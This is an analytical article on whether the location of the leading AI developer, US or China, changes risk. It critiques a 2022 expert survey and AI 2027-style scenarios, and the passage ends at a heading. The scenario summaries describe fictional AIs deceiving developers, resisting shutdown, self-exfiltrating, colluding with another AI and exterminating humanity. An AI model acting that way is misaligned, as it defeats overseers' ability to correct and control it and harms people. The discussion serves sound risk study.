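# US-EU or Asia-Pacific leadership in advanced AI: what the leading country's location means in safety scenarios

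## Why the location of the leading AI developer might matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer, while older AI products usually did one. Only a few companies can afford to build frontier AI, and most of them are in the United States or China. People who study AI's dangers therefore ask whether it matters which country's companies lead. Some think location itself affects the risk, so the same advance in AI would be more or less dangerous depending on where its developers are.

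Much of this work takes the form of scenarios. In a scenario, writers assume that something happens, for instance that Chinese developers draw level with American ones by 2028, and trace what would follow, whether or not they think the assumption likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability, and events can prove it wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the work of more than 100 experts, presents the two separately. It contains forecasts of AI capabilities from a project with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, that range from stagnation to much faster progress by 2030.

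A scenario in which China leads does not show how likely that outcome is. Writers can also use scenarios to argue for a policy. *2028* (2026), a paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, compares a future in which the US has a commanding lead with one in which Chinese developers are close behind, and uses the contrast to recommend tighter limits on China's access to chips.

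### What it means to lead

In most safety scenarios, the leader is the country whose developers have the most capable model. Analysts measure the lead by how many months earlier those developers reach a given level of capability than another country's. A country can also lead in compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) needed to train and run AI systems, or in use, if its businesses, hospitals and government offices adopt AI faster than those elsewhere.

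Anthropic lists four fronts of competition: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability through the economic upheaval that AI may bring. It ranks intelligence first because it thinks capability drives most of the rest. It also concedes that China could overcome a deficit in intelligence by deploying slightly weaker models sooner and selling them cheaply worldwide.

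In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Hass (2026) put that question to two specialists, and both thought "race" too simple a word. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said the two countries have different aims. American companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task a human can, while Chinese policymakers mostly want AI in factories, schools, drug research and public services. Chan expects American developers to stay ahead in models and software, and China to innovate faster in robots because it has the largest supply chain for robot parts and the largest manufacturing industry in which to use them. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, would bet on the United States for invention but thought the spread of AI through an economy mattered more than leading at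 the frontier. A country can therefore lead in one sense while trailing in another.

Compute is the factor in AI leadership that governments can most easily control. American and allied companies make the best chips, and the US government uses export controls to keep them from China. These controls legally limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries. Developers with less compute can stay close in other ways, such as distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts on American services.

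Many of the best-known Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model and alter it. A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights, and other people can remove the safeguards. The country where the model was developed then has little control over where it is used. Edelman told Hass that some American companies run Chinese open models because they cost about 5 per cent as much as American ones, though the companies are uneasy about this and do not publicise it.

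An expert survey in 2022 compared two broad regions, "US-EU" and "Asia-Pacific". In practice, the comparison is now between the United States and China. The strongest models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail them by some months, roughly six according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. No third country has developers of similar strength near the frontier. Europe acts mainly as a regulator, through the European Union's AI Act, though it also has some control over the chip supply, because only the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard Europeans worry both that Washington might cut off American AI services their companies had come to depend on and that Chinese infrastructure would carry its own security risks.

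### Four things that "location" runs together

Saying that a developer is "in" a country can mean that its headquarters are there, that its chips are there, that the country's law binds it, or that the country's government could seize or direct its systems. An American company that trains its models in Texas is in the United States in all four senses. Several Chinese developers are now in different countries depending on which sense is used, largely because of the export controls.

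Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes one such case. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Sending that much data over the internet could have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data centre, with advanced chips from Nvidia, the American market leader. The engineers planned to train the model there and bring it home. The company had used the same data centre the year before through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who was using the chips, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny.

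The developer in this case was Chinese and the chips were in Malaysia. Malaysian law covered the local entity and the building, while American export law covered the chips. During training, the Malaysian government could have shut down the servers. Once the engineers had carried the finished model back to Beijing, China's government was best placed to take it or give orders about it.

Larger companies did the same. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned and run by non-Chinese firms. This was legal at the time. Chinese law still barred the companies from taking private data out of the country, so they had to customise models on Chinese clients' own data within China. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer,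 trained its models in China, having built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect.

American regulators have since tied their rules more closely to headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, restated this principle in May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The guidance did not cover renting chips that someone else owned. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a further rule against remote access through data centres in third countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains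 that the rule can apply even to chips that a foreign data centre installed earlier, if the centre begins to supply large amounts of computing power to a Chinese-headquartered customer. Operators that already have such customers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or drop them. Much depends on enforcement, since remote access supplies an estimated 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to a figure from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cited by Mint.

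A government can also keep power over a company that has moved its headquarters abroad. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding or market research for its user. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and moved its operations to Singapore in mid-2025. News' *Caught between great powers* (2026) reports that a source told the news agency AFP the move was mainly due to an American investigation of one of the company's US investors. In December 2025, Meta announced that it would buy the company for a reported $2 billion. China's economic planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, by which time the Chinese authorities had reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reports that Manus confirmed in August that it would operate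 independently again.

Accounts differ on how far Manus had moved out of China. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, writes that its parent, Butterfly Effect, had re-incorporated in Singapore, whereas A News reports that the parent was still registered in China. Manus also built its product on Western companies' models and had no frontier model of its own. The case is therefore good evidence of Beijing's control over a firm and its staff, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a frontier model.

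The United States has similarly used its control of chips to pressure a company headquartered abroad. In 2024 it made G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that G42 would otherwise have lost both its access to Nvidia chips and a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

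The location of a developer's headquarters is the easiest of these facts to establish, and the 2022 survey used it. It is a reasonable guide to the other facts for most American developers, but is less reliable for companies that train models abroad or have moved.

### How location could change risk

Location might affect how carefully a developer builds its system. The main fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Guarding against it takes time, testing and a willingness to hold back a system that fails, all of which a country's laws and professional habits might encourage or discourage. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules and norms for building it, and that those norms will help determine whether it is safe. This argument holds only if developers in different countries behave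 differently and the difference affects whatever would go wrong. But Bengio and colleagues report that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood and that tests before release do not reliably predict how risky a system will be in use. These scientific limits apply in every country, and a developer's care will achieve less if it cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

An AI system that does what its developers want can still be dangerous if people or states use it to do harm, which is called misuse. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI would let them do without those people. Anthropic also points to its own model from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such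 a model first, China's government would have had the first use of it. Chan, who dislikes the language of a race, agreed on this point, telling Hass that it would be bad for the United States if China got a model of that level first and could try it on American defences.

Any government that controls a much stronger AI system than its neighbours have could use it against them or against its own citizens, and people disagree about how far democratic institutions would prevent that. This risk depends on which government can command the system, and the company's registered address may be a misleading guide to that. Location affects misuse by criminals and other private groups less directly, through whether a country's developers keep their models closed or publish the weights.

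How much the leading country matters depends on whether the main concern is misalignment or misuse by a state. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape its makers' control will care mainly about how carefully they build it. That person may see little difference between the United States and China, because a government cannot make much use of a system that does not obey it. Who the makers are and whom they answer to will matter much more to someone who expects them to keep control.

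The rest of the effect comes from how rivals react. Bengio and colleagues define a "race to the bottom" as competition that drives competitors to gradually reduce safety precautions to gain an advantage. Anthropic expects a similar dynamic if American and Chinese developers are closely matched, with companies releasing models sooner and with less testing, and governments hesitating to regulate for fear of falling behind. Hass observes that the Trump administration already often refers to a race with China when it explains its policy of limiting regulation of AI companies.

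Governments react to one another's policies as well as to one another's models. Chan thinks the export controls slow Chinese developers in the near term and have also spurred China to try to reproduce the whole semiconductor industry within its own borders, which no country has done. After the rule of November 2026, Beijing promised "necessary steps" to protect its interests, and an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* thought these might include tighter limits on exports of critical minerals.

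Edelman worried most about a military crisis in which an air defence system that uses AI brings down a plane and nobody on either side can explain what the system did. Two governments that had each hurried such systems into service would have less time to talk before deciding how to respond. That danger depends on haste and mistrust between them, and it could be just as great if China were a few months ahead as if the United States were.

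## The 2022 expert survey that scored regions for risk

In 2022 Kilian, Ventura and Bailey of the National Intelligence University, an American government university for intelligence staff, asked AI experts which region would build advanced AI first and how each region's lead would affect security. Their paper, *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports a much better score for a "US-EU" lead than for an "Asia-Pacific" one. They combined these scores with scores for more than 40 other possibilities to construct four futures, and the most severe begins outside the West.

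Region was a minor part of the project. Kilian and colleagues do not mention it in their abstract, where they emphasise doubts about a single powerful AI agent and concern about systems that seek influence. They posted the paper in November 2022 and last revised it in November 2023, and a version appeared in the journal *Futures*. The study matters here because respondents rated region by itself. Written scenarios usually combine the leading country with a particular pace of progress and degree of rivalry, which makes the country's own effect hard to isolate.

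### How the method builds a future

The researchers used general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting parts that are hard to measure. Analysts divide the problem into dimensions, list the possible states of each, and study how the states combine.

Kilian and colleagues chose 14 dimensions. Six describe the technology: how capable AI becomes, how quickly it advances, how widely it spreads, when it arrives, what speeds it up, and whether current methods are enough to produce it. Three describe the competition and the dangers, including which technical safety problem proves hardest. The other five concern control: safety techniques, international governance, companies' own safety standards, the kind of organisation that develops the system, and the region where it does so.

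Each dimension has three or four possible states, which the researchers call conditions. For competition, the conditions are cooperation, isolation, monopoly by technology companies, and an arms race led by governments. A scenario takes one condition from each dimension, and the researchers calculate that there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, possible scenarios. That calculation uses four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three, which makes 46 conditions, but the researchers count 47.

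Respondents scored each condition individually on its likelihood and impact. The researchers received 79 responses on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which they attributed to how much speculation the impact questions required. Kilian, then a graduate student, had recruited some of the respondents through *AI Alternative Futures*, an April 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. He told people there that they could skip any question, so fewer than 42 may have scored the regions for impact.

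The researchers averaged the answers for each condition and then combined the conditions in pairs. They averaged the two conditions' scores to get each pair's impact and likelihood. Human-level AI, for example, scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood, while a fast but anticipated advance driven by competition scored 0.50 and 0.55. As a pair, they have an impact of 0.62 and a likelihood of 0.53.

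The researchers then checked for consistency by removing pairs that made no sense, such as a condition paired with itself, which left 1,120 pairs. Since 47 conditions can form only 1,081 different pairs, the model probably also included three speculative superintelligence scenarios from the end of the questionnaire. In most studies of this type, a small group of experts works through the problem together, but Kilian and colleagues replaced much of that discussion with survey averages and computer calculations.

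The researchers then used a clustering algorithm called k-means to sort the pairs into four groups. Each pair is a point on a chart of impact against likelihood. The algorithm places four centres on the chart, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers matched each condition to one of the groups and wrote a story for each group.

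### The regions and their scores

The location question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for AI that can do most human cognitive tasks. A separate document, *Definitions for Conditions*, defined three regions. "USA-Western European" (US-EU) meant companies with headquarters in the United States or the EU, and close allies "often considered 'western'", such as Australia and Japan. "Asia-Pacific" meant the rest of Asia, including China, plus the Pacific islands, Russia and the Middle East. The third region was Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean.

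| Region that first develops HLMI | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---:|---:|
| US-EU | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Asia-Pacific | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The likelihoods add up to 1.59, although only one region can be first. Respondents rated each region separately, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so their answers did not have to add up to one. If the likelihoods are rescaled to add up to one, they become about 49, 34 and 17 per cent. These figures are still rough, because the likelihood form, *Instructions*, gave respondents two different scales. "Very likely" meant 80 to 95 per cent in the introduction and 91 to 100 per cent above the questions. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the likelihood of an Asian lead, which is at or below 50 per cent in the text but 0.54 in the score table. The order of the regions is more reliable than the numbers.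 Kilian told respondents that the exercise was not a forecast.

For the impact scores, Kilian used a worksheet, also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, to ask respondents to suppose that a condition had come about and rate its effect on "society, technical safety, and security". The five answers ran from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease", with "no effect" in the middle, and the researchers converted them to numbers between 0 and 1. The results show that a high number means respondents expected the condition to make the world less secure. A sudden leap to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, scored 0.88, AI that seeks influence scored 0.84, and slow progress scored 0.20.

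If the five answers were evenly spaced, "no effect" would be 0.5. The US-EU score of 0.20 would then be close to "somewhat increase" security, and the Asia-Pacific score of 0.66 would fall between "no effect" and "somewhat decrease". On this reading, the average respondent thought a US-EU lead would make the world safer and an Asia-Pacific lead would make it moderately less safe. Kilian and colleagues describe low scores as "low impact", which is confusing because a development that made everyone much safer would have a large impact and still score close to zero.

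The regional gap of 0.46 is large for this survey. HLMI within 20 years scored 0.78 for impact and HLMI after more than 40 years scored 0.34, a gap of 0.44. Respondents therefore thought the developer's region mattered about as much as this difference in timing. The regional gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few answers. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, an average of 42 scores would have a standard error of about 0.05.

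The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In one passage of the recruitment post, Kilian described the impact scale as running from greatly increasing to decreasing "risk", but the worksheet used "security". That reverses the scale, so anyone who followed the post would have pulled the averages towards the middle. An earlier version of the survey, *Scenario Mapping*, used a third scale, from "high positive" to "high negative" for civilisation.

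Kilian also told respondents who were unsure about impact to choose the best or worst option available and rank the conditions accordingly. Someone who thought HLMI would be equally dangerous wherever it appeared could have taken this as an instruction to rank the regions anyway, which may explain some of the gap. Kilian acknowledged in the post that the impact section could be "especially vague and hard to judge" and told a commenter that the survey was "rather ambiguous".

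### Pairing a region with an arms race

The averaging step limits what the study can show about region. An arms race scored 0.86 for impact. Averaging that with the score for an Asia-Pacific lead gives (0.66 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.76, and averaging it with the score for a US-EU lead gives (0.20 + 0.86) / 2 = 0.53. Changing the leading region therefore changes the result by 0.23, half the difference between the two regions' scores.

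Slow progress, with its impact of 0.20, is a very different partner. The Asia-Pacific pair now comes to 0.43 and the US-EU pair to 0.20, and the difference is again 0.23. It has to be, because the partner's score appears in both averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. All that remains is half the gap between the two regions:

(0.66 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.23

The survey had experts score each condition on its own, so it could not show whether the importance of the leader's location depends on other conditions. For example, one expert might think location matters enormously in an arms race, when governments direct the laboratories, but hardly at all once international inspectors are at work. Another might think it matters only in calmer times, because everyone cuts corners in an arms race. If both gave the same scores to each condition, their results would be identical despite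 this disagreement. To tell their views apart, the researchers would have had to ask about combinations, such as an Asia-Pacific lead during an arms race.

The figure of 0.23 has no special meaning either, because it depends on the decision to combine conditions two at a time. If Kilian and colleagues had averaged the impact of all 14 conditions in a complete scenario, changing the region would have moved the total by only about 0.03.

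Averaging causes a different problem for likelihood. The chance of two conditions both occurring can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one. An Asia-Pacific lead scored 0.54 for likelihood and a sudden leap to superintelligence scored 0.45, so the chance of both is at most 0.45, or about 0.24 if they are independent. Averaging gives 0.50. A pair's likelihood score is used to place it on the chart and is not the probability that both conditions will occur.

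### The network and the four futures

To find relationships between conditions, Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations between the scores and drew a network linking strongly correlated conditions. They then searched the network for cliques, which are groups whose members all link to one another.

The Asia-Pacific condition fell into a group with an arms race, a sudden leap in capability, weak international governance, declining safety standards and HLMI within 20 years. The US-EU condition fell into a group with cooperation, strong governance, better safety standards and HLMI more than 40 years away. A reader could easily take this as evidence that experts expect Asian leadership to bring arms races and Western leadership to bring cooperation.

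The data cannot support that conclusion, because nobody rated the conditions together. A correlation shows at most that people who gave one condition a high score tended to give the other a high score too. Someone who rated every condition as dangerous would contribute to that correlation even if they had no view on how Asian leadership and arms races are connected.

The researchers' method makes the correlations even weaker as evidence. To compare whole dimensions, they first averaged the conditions within each one. For developer location, this merges the three regions into a single number and hides any difference between them. The resulting correlations are extremely high, such as 0.993 between the type of competition and the type of developer. Individual survey answers rarely agree so closely, which suggests that the researchers correlated averages rather than individual answers.

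One of the survey's charts plots averages of responses in groups of ten. If the correlations used the same groups, the 42 impact responses would have supplied only about four data points and the 79 likelihood responses about eight. High correlations easily arise by chance among so few points.

The groups in the network also divide the conditions almost exactly by impact score, so the network adds little to the scores. The Asia-Pacific condition is in a group with a sudden leap (0.88), an arms race (0.86), influence-seeking AI (0.84) and early arrival (0.78), while the US-EU condition is in a group with widely shared AI (0.40) and late arrival (0.34).

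The four futures came out of the clustering, with each condition assigned to one of them.

- "Balancing Act" takes place in the US or EU. Countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic, big technology companies lose their dominance, and AI progresses slowly. Cyberattacks are the main danger, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
- "Accelerating Change" is also Western. Several powerful companies develop AI faster than institutions can adjust, and power moves from states to corporations. Advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
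- "Shadow Intelligent Networks" has the same dates and again begins in the West. Many limited AI systems connect with one another, and the network as a whole becomes capable and hard to control.
- "Emergence" begins in a non-Western state during an arms race. One company or government programme keeps its system secret, and the system makes a sudden leap in ability before 2042. The researchers rate this future as less likely than the others and by far the most severe, with AI that seeks power among its main dangers.

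The clustering explains much of why the Asia-Pacific condition was placed in "Emergence", which grouped conditions with high impact scores and middling or low likelihoods. A sudden leap scored 0.88 for impact and 0.45 for likelihood, control by a single organisation scored 0.75 and 0.38, and arrival within 20 years scored 0.78 and 0.42. The Asia-Pacific condition, at 0.66 and 0.54, was closer to these than the US-EU condition, which had low impact and high likelihood. A condition on any other subject could have been placed in "Emergence" if it had similar scores.

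The researchers wrote a story to connect the conditions only after this sorting. The scenario is legitimate, since a fast, secret breakthrough in an Asian country is possible and governments might want to prepare for it. But "Emergence" is not evidence that an Asian lead would make a sudden leap or an arms race more likely. The same caution applies to the three Western futures, whose milder outcomes partly reflect the low impact score that respondents gave a Western lead.

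### What the respondents may have had in mind

The strongest regional result is therefore the gap between 0.20 and 0.66. Respondents did not have to explain their scores, and several beliefs could have produced the gap.

Some respondents may have feared misuse by an authoritarian government, and others careless testing by Asian developers. Others may have been thinking of rivalry, in which case much of the added danger would come from an American decision to drop precautions to catch up. An American respondent might also have read "security" as the security of the United States. These beliefs call for different policies. Someone worried about careless testing might want to share safety methods with Chinese developers, while someone worried about an authoritarian government's use of AI might want to keep the technology from those developers.

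The scores also concern a distant and uncertain date. Kilian gave a time frame of 2030 to 2100, and respondents thought HLMI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years. Respondents rating an Asia-Pacific lead in 2055 had to guess which governments would be in power and what safety rules they would have, so their ratings may be of little use for judging the Chinese and American developers of 2026.

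The regional boundaries make the gap even harder to interpret because they mix geography with politics. Japan counts as Western because it is a close ally of the United States, while India shares a region with China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. South Korea could belong to either group, since it is in East Asia and is also a close American ally. The Asia-Pacific score combines democracies with dictatorships and includes American partners, so it is a poor guide to how risk depends on either form of government or rivalry with the United States. It is also a regional average, from which a separate score for China cannot be calculated.

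Respondents may have had different regional boundaries in mind. The likelihood form, *Instructions*, printed definitions beside most of its questions, but for location it showed only the names of the three regions. A respondent who did not open the separate definitions would probably have placed Japan in Asia-Pacific.

Kilian and colleagues approached universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, organisations concerned with threats to human survival, and individual machine-learning researchers and risk analysts who work on AI. They also recruited through online AI alignment forums and at a conference at Stanford University. The respondents had thought about advanced AI more than most people, which is a good reason to survey them, but they came largely from the same professional circles. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge "a strong Western bias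 in the sample population" that probably affected the study's futures.

The form included questions about familiarity with AI safety and governance but none about nationality or country of residence, so the scores can't be compared by where respondents are from or where they live. The result would be much more persuasive if experts in Beijing had also rated a US-EU lead as safer. If they had rated an Asian lead as safer, the scores might mostly reflect people's trust in institutions they know.

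The researchers' employer may have influenced the survey's design, because the researchers drew the regional boundaries and wrote the stories. A team from an Asian university might have done both differently. This does not discredit the scores, which came from the respondents. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the US government.

Larger and more recent panels have similar gaps in membership. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It recruited them through a database of conference attendees and authors, professional networks, participants' recommendations and an open form. Despite an effort to recruit widely, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Only 17, about 6 per cent, came from Asia, although it is home to most of the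 leading developers outside the United States.

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own. The method would suit the regional question well because it would show whether people who give an Asian lead a bad score are thinking about dictatorship, careless testing or an American reaction.

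Participants in the 2026 study rated 24 risks and judged how exposed various industries and kinds of organisation were to them, but did not compare countries. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. The panel estimated that, without new measures against it, this risk had a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. That estimate applies to racing in general, whoever is ahead.

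A regional comparison would have been difficult with this panel in any case. Participants rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so 34 to 163 people rated each one. If the 17 Asian experts rated risks at the same rate as everyone else, two to ten of them would have rated any given risk.

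## How later scenarios use the leading country

Most scenarios since the 2022 survey are stories, and the leading country is one of many choices their authors make at the start. A reader can test how much the country matters by swapping it, for example by imagining that a Chinese company leads and an American one follows. If the story would then end differently, the reason should be one of the three effects of location described earlier: developers take more or less care, a different government commands the system, or rivals react differently.

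This swap can be narrow or wide. A narrow swap exchanges only the nationalities, so the Chinese leader has the American company's chips and its distance from the nearest competitor. A wide swap also includes the real differences between the countries, such as China's smaller supply of advanced chips and its one-party government. Some endings still hold after a narrow swap but not after a wide one. The scenarios do not include this test, so the results are inferences from their plots.

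### An American leader and a Chinese follower

Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people, including US Vice President Vance, have read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of how superintelligence might arrive. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors drew on about 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they meant the result as a prediction.

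AI 2027 makes an invented American company, OpenBrain, the leader and an invented Chinese company, DeepCent, the follower. It uses DeepCent to avoid singling out DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba or another real firm. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has around 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China's government starts to merge the work of its AI companies and builds a huge data centre at a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. DeepCent still advances at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, but in the autumn it is just two months behind.

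By then OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. But Agent-4 also makes the company's progress on algorithms about 50 times faster, so giving it up would greatly slow that progress. The story then splits into two endings, one in which a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

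In *AI 2027*'s "race" ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and American officials come to rely on the successor's advice. China's leader fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government and, after hearing from Chinese safety researchers, that the systems may be misaligned, so he offers large concessions in return for a joint pause. OpenBrain's leadership asks the US president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the race goes on. DeepCent's AI turns out to be misaligned too. The two AIs agree to support each other against humans. They persuade both governments to replace the two systems with a jointly designed AI, which wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030.

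This ending would still work if only the leading country changed. A Chinese leader could have the same hidden fault in its model, the same rival two months behind and the same reluctance to stop. Nothing in American law or professional habits makes OpenBrain careful enough to avoid disaster. The pressure to keep going comes from the rival, and *AI 2027* predicts in its list of takeaways that an international race to superintelligence will lead developers to cut corners on safety.

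China's leader is more cautious than the American president in this ending, but he is also losing, so a pause would help him. Chinese officials want a mutual slowdown in the other ending too, when they expect the United States to pull away. The scenario doesn't present either country as inherently more cautious, and an American president who was three months behind might make the same offer.

### What the slowdown depends on

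In *AI 2027*'s "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds a weaker model that reasons in plain English, so that people can read its plans. The company loses its whole lead as a result. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over private industry, to have the next five American developers sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent, which is five times DeepCent's share. OpenBrain slowly moves ahead again, this time with a model that does what its makers intended.

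DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same fault as Agent-4 but cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government orders it to adopt a quick safety method, which fails. The resulting AI secretly makes a deal with the American system that betrays China. China's government falls in 2030, and most countries join a world federation under American control.

A wide swap would make it much harder for the leader to take this pause without losing its lead. In August 2027 American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and OpenBrain can make up for lost time by using its domestic competitors' chips. China has 10 per cent, and DeepCent already uses almost all of it, so a Chinese leader would have no such reserve. The leader's country therefore affects how careful it can be without losing its lead, even if developers everywhere are equally willing to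 be careful.

American institutions also play a part in *AI 2027*. Someone inside OpenBrain leaks the warning about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and public pressure contributes to the vote to slow down. A worker at a Chinese company would have fewer places to take such a memo. But the same leak and public anger also precede the ending in which the race continues, so *AI 2027* suggests that a free press makes caution more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

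Replacing the US with China as the leading country makes the most difference after OpenBrain has solved its technical problem. Its AI then obeys a committee of technology executives and government officials, including the president. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this committee could either give up its power or keep it indefinitely. In the better case, some members object to a plot and alert the press or Congress, and control gradually passes to a wider group. This would be much harder in China, where the committee would answer to a ruling party that no independent legislature can challenge. However, the American committee could also end democracy.

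The two endings are a poor guide to the effect of the vote itself. The authors first wrote the race ending, which they found the most plausible continuation. They then looked for a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point, which was harder to write. They say that this slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions and that they do not recommend it as a plan.

In February 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies use an insider's password to copy Agent-2 in under two hours, so the United States is no longer the only country that can use the system. AI 2027 predicts that no American project will be secure against such an attack by 2027. The United States retaliates by trying to sabotage DeepCent, but this has little immediate effect because China has moved much of its computing power to a guarded site with no outside connections. If China led instead and had the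 same security, its leading company might protect its model from theft better than OpenBrain does.

### Three American companies and a brief Chinese lead

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, early 2026) changes two of the main assumptions in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario. OpenBrain is now only one month ahead of two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. DeepCent starts more than six months behind.

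The important differences in caution are now between American companies. OpenBrain spends 3 per cent of its computing power on safety, Elaris spends 7 per cent, and NeuroMorph goes from 4 to 9 per cent after its model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Elaris at first declines to use a faster method of reasoning that people cannot read. It later adopts the method with the help of NeuroMorph's research, and its resulting model, Elara-3, is mostly aligned.

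Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. In China it joins forces with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. The US government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the president has Agent-4 shut down. Many Chinese experts, misled by DeepCent's model, suspect that the Americans called Agent-4 misaligned because it would not serve American ambitions. DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 anyway, but Agent-4 has already copied itself elsewhere. Rivalry is harmful here because it gives one country a reason to distrust the other's safety evidence, and the same could happen with the countries reversed.

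With the knowledge it gained from Agent-4, DeepCent overtakes the American companies in early November 2027. The leading country does change here, but only for about a month and as a result of theft. The Americans maintain precautions in response. The president moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which had already absorbed NeuroMorph, and the combined company devotes 20 per cent of its computing power to alignment and control. The United States regains a narrow lead in December. This reaction is much calmer than the one in *AI 2027*'s race ending, but this scenario assumes from the outset that the US government is somewhat more competent and that alignment is slightly easier.

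Agent-4 then publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it, partly because they fear American domination more than they fear the AI. After an Iranian attack on an Elaris data centre, the three AI systems negotiate. Humans keep Earth, but the misaligned systems get rights to three-quarters of space. A US-led world government follows, as in the slowdown ending.

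Steven, the scenario's author, concludes that competition makes companies reluctant to slow down. But he thinks it also makes them release powerful models earlier, so the public learns of the dangers sooner, and increases the chance that at least one company builds an aligned system. If he is right, the number of serious developers in the leading country could matter more than which country it is. A scenario with three leading Chinese companies and one American follower could therefore end in much the same bargain, though a Chinese-led government would speak for humanity. If China had merged its developers into one, as it does in *AI 2027*, there might be no equivalent of Elaris to turn to.

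Steven tried two other endings and was surprised to arrive back at one so close to the slowdown ending. He could not tell whether this reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo commented that the events felt a bit too fast and too optimistic, and accepted that Agent-4's quiet shutdown in *AI 2027* had been a flaw.

### From prediction to advice

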